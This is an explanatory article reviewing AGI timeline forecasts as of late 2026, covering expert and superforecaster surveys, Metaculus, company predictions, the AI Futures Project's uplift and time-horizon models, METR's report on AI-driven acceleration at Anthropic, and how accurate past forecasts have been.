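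The same experts expect AI to have large effects sooner than that. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, well above their 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Both answers can be right because AI could transform society without beating excellent professionals in every occupation. Expectations have also risen. Among experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought the most likely outcome was a technology on the scale of electricity grew from 38% to 53%.

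In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, thousands of AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047. They also estimated a 25% chance by the early 2030s, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours. The researchers answered before the first reasoning models appeared, so their views may have changed a good deal.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, had the earliest dates of the three. In February 2026 its users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Their four-part test for AGI includes general robotic ability, which makes it harder to meet than most definitions. But it does not require long independent work or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

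| Forecasters | What they expect AI to do | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | Outperform excellent professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost, if the panel recognises this before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Not given | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Do every task better or more cheaply than people | Early 2030s | 2047 |
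| Metaculus users, February 2026 | Pass a four-part test that includes robotics | 2029 | 2033 |

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports on a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% of the 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey asked about methods, not dates, so a researcher could hold this view and still expect AGI by 2030 if someone finds a better approach in time. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach, because reasoning models were only six months old at the time and developers have since changed how they train them.

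### Predictions from companies and investors

People who run AI companies give much earlier dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, expects it in two to three years.

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but argues that a more precise one, accompanied by predictions for the years before, would have been better. It concludes that the prediction probably won't come true. Anyone will be able to check within months, though people may disagree about what "smarter" means.

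In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich listed nine predictions for the next 12 months in his *State of AI Report*. The last is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so it is hard to see how anyone could grade the prediction. This is odd because the report grades its own predictions each year. It counted two of its previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, and it requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them.

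### Extrapolating the speed-up in programming

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published one of the most detailed forecasting models. It estimates when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is much narrower than human-level intelligence, but the group expects it to speed up later AI progress.

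The group's earlier model relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model extrapolates uplift minus one, which is the gain from AI. If this gain doubles every D months, the wait is

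months = D × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20, and that the gain (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how this result depends on each input.

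| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 months | 42 months | February 2030 |

The lower starting values are the two estimates from METR's repeat trial. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. But both estimates are consistent with AI having no effect, which would mean a current uplift of 1, and the formula gives no date for that value.

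Starting from an uplift of 1.2 in August 2026 is probably too pessimistic, because METR measured that figure with agents from late 2025. If uplift was 1.2 in November 2025 and the gain then doubled every five months, uplift would have reached about 1.7 by August. The remaining wait would be 24 months, close to Kokotajlo's 21. The model's forecast therefore depends less on the starting point than on whether the gain doubles every five months.

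The evidence for that rate is weak. According to the AI Futures Project, surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 with a model from September 2025 and at 4 with one from seven months later. The gain above 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled every two months. The later model was unusually good for its date, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months because researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

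The group argues that employees' reports could still be used to measure the growth of uplift if employees always exaggerated it by the same amount, but they may not. The surveys also aren't directly comparable, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a different kind of average. Programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so self-reports are a poor basis for a precise growth rate.

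In the full model, the gain can speed up as AI takes over more coding tasks, and the model also accounts for trends in computing power and staff numbers. It can also estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive from time horizons or from the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased. One of them had seen the simple model's result before choosing his uplift numbers.

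The forecasters adjust the model's output for things it leaves out. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Eli Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same with the group's older model, and now thinks his adjusted date of 2030 looks better than that model's December 2028. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

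### How the group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group later explained that 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, and that the authors' medians were somewhat later. People often say the group predicted AGI for 2027 and then backed down, but the most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail. If a person gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely year even though that person thinks AGI will probably come later.

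The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A major reason was its lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

Forecasts moved earlier again within months, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward by well over a year. He now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year of work instead of three. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, that change accounts for about six months of the shift.

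| When the group published it | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

Some sources still cite old versions of these dates. In October 2026, Voss reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2034, but that revision dated from January, and the group had moved its dates earlier twice since then.

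### The November 2026 update

The largest change came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic found that AI progress there had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that share is applied multiplicatively, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their August model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs.

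The update concerns two harder milestones than the Automated Coder:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so good that a company would sooner rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance before 2029. In November, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Members of the group gave it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028.

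Lifland and colleagues reached these dates by several methods. Simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, three months away. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May. The group published the update quickly and said it might contain errors.

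Most of this change depends on one report. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up at Anthropic from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, its contribution could be anywhere from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 2.4. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

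Some readers forecast progress at least as fast as the AI Futures Project did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps feeding on itself. She works at METR but did not work on the report. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. His estimate also assumes that nobody slows development down.

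Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these changes but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought some people were overreacting, and that Anthropic and OpenAI's own statements should have persuaded them months earlier.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that extra computing for experiments may explain much of the acceleration, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. According to one model he cites, doubling the usual growth of experimental computing would make progress 1.24 times as fast. If the effects multiply, however, a total speed-up of 2 still leaves a factor of 1.6 for AI and everything else, so extra computing alone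 would account for little of the speed-up.

Tadepalli has a better case against the staff polls that others used to explain the speed-up. In October, Anthropic's researchers reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, which seems absurd. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. He takes this to mean a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But GPT-5.2 was already a useful programming tool, so the answer measures the gain over an older AI, not over having no AI.

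Tadepalli's most important objection applies even if METR is completely right. METR's report is about AI research, where companies have plenty of data and can test ideas on computers. Going from AI research to expertise in every other field might require data that nobody has collected. The AI Futures Project models this step as more AI research, but METR did not study the step.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

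Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In their November discussion, which Patel recorded, Erdil called this the main difference between them. In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays about the same, but AI systems find better ways to use them. Those improvements produce better AI researchers, which find further improvements, and the loop might produce ten years of progress in six months.

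Erdil thinks the evidence for this is insufficient and gives it a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years. If it doesn't happen, he expects a slower process, in line with his median date of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects today's weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of training data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

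The two forecasters disagree less than the 13-year gap between their dates suggests. Both think AI could surpass every human expert before 2029, and both think a slower outcome is possible. Their dates are medians, and a median jumps when the chance of the fast outcome passes 50%. Someone who gives the fast outcome a 45% chance may have a median in the 2030s, while someone who gives it 55% has a median of 2028.

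Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so evidence four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it is not would raise his estimate to 50%. METR's report might be such evidence for someone who trusts it, but Erdil gave his estimate after it came out.

Both men want governments to prepare, and both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty with it. They disagree about how well future AI would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly behave nicely.

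Events in 2027 will partly test their views. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. If 2027 ends without automated AI research, that will be strong evidence against Kokotajlo's view but almost none against Erdil's.

### How accurate recent forecasts have been

Nobody can check forecasts of AGI yet, but forecasters have also made smaller predictions that can be checked. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A version of Google DeepMind's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. 80,000 Hours notes that the superforecasters were also wrong about the growth of computing for AI training.

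The 2026 panel made a similar mistake. When its survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The panel seems to have missed because it expected progress to slow to METR's long-term trend since 2019. Its forecast of growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December implies one doubling about every 216 days, which is close to that trend. The faster pace since 2023 would have given 5.8 hours by the end of the year. Some panelists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but it did not happen that spring.

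The error does not show that the panel's date of 2050 is too late, let alone by how much. Forecasters can underestimate programming tools and still be right that AI will struggle for decades in some of the many occupations the definition covers. But forecasters who keep underestimating near-term progress should probably move their long-term dates somewhat earlier.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. He also graded his own predictions from March 2025 and found them better than most, though they too underestimated the pace of progress.

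AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to disagree, since only one of its five settled predictions came true. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents by 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be extreme, and counts a prediction as wrong even if it comes true a year late. The prediction about code fits Todd's rule fairly well, since Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by the second quarter of 2026, but Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists doesn't fit it, because hospitals still employ them a decade later.

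The AI Futures Project has graded its own AI 2027 scenario several times. For each measurable prediction, it compares actual progress with the predicted progress. If something took 16 months instead of 12, the pace was 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the overall pace at about 65% in February and later raised this to 75%. By August, the group estimated 70% to 90%.

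The grade depends on how one combines the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One reply was that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction, which is evidence that customers find AI useful.

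The scenario correctly predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the leading American ones; the measured gap is about seven months. It wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026. The group doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the level of security the scenario predicted for the leading company.

In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. This speedup is closely related to uplift, which had been furthest behind the scenario's predictions at the start of the year. If both estimates are right, this is remarkable progress, but the reversal could also mean that nobody yet measures this quantity well. Even so, the scenario, which many people dismissed as science fiction in 2025, has been more accurate about the following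 18 months than most surveys.

### Effects of wording, selection and commercial interest

The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for automating every task and 2116 for automating every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be much closer. Some respondents may have been thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, where the public might insist on a human. But they also gave AI about a 25% chance of being able to do every task by 2033, and only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by then. Many seem to have answered each question by intuition without comparing their answers.

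The panel's question is about when most of its members will agree that AGI exists. That may be some time after the first system qualifies, because someone has to test it in many occupations and panellists may be slow to change their minds.

The choice of forecasters matters almost as much. Three groups have forecast AGI using Metaculus's four-part definition. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. In February 2026, Metaculus users gave 25% by 2029. ChatGPT's release between the first two forecasts explains part of this gap of almost twenty years, and much of the rest probably comes from who took part.

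Each way of choosing forecasters has its own bias. People who expect AI to change everything are more likely to study it, join a forecasting team about it or work at an AI company. Superforecasters are less affected by this self-selection, but many know little about the technology, and their track records are mostly on political and economic events within a year or two. AI researchers know the methods, but a specialist in one kind of algorithm may never have thought much about the pace of the whole field.

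AI company leaders have an incentive to predict AGI soon because it helps them raise money and recruit staff. They also see new models months before anyone else, which may be why their recent forecasts have been more accurate than those of more neutral groups. A buyer can treat their predictions as evidence of what is in development and still expect it to arrive later than they predict.

Commercial interest also affects what other forecasters can see. Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence the public could read, and in the same week told potential shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. That statement could attract investors but also invite regulation, so it is less clear which way commercial interest would bias it than it would be for an ordinary sales claim.

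The AI Futures Project has no product to sell, but it may still want people to believe its forecasts, because it argues for a pause in frontier AI development and an early date makes a pause seem more urgent. However, it has published its inputs and its failures, and it lets readers run its model with their own numbers. This makes its forecasts much easier to criticise than a date from a chief executive or an unexplained prediction such as "AGI 2027".
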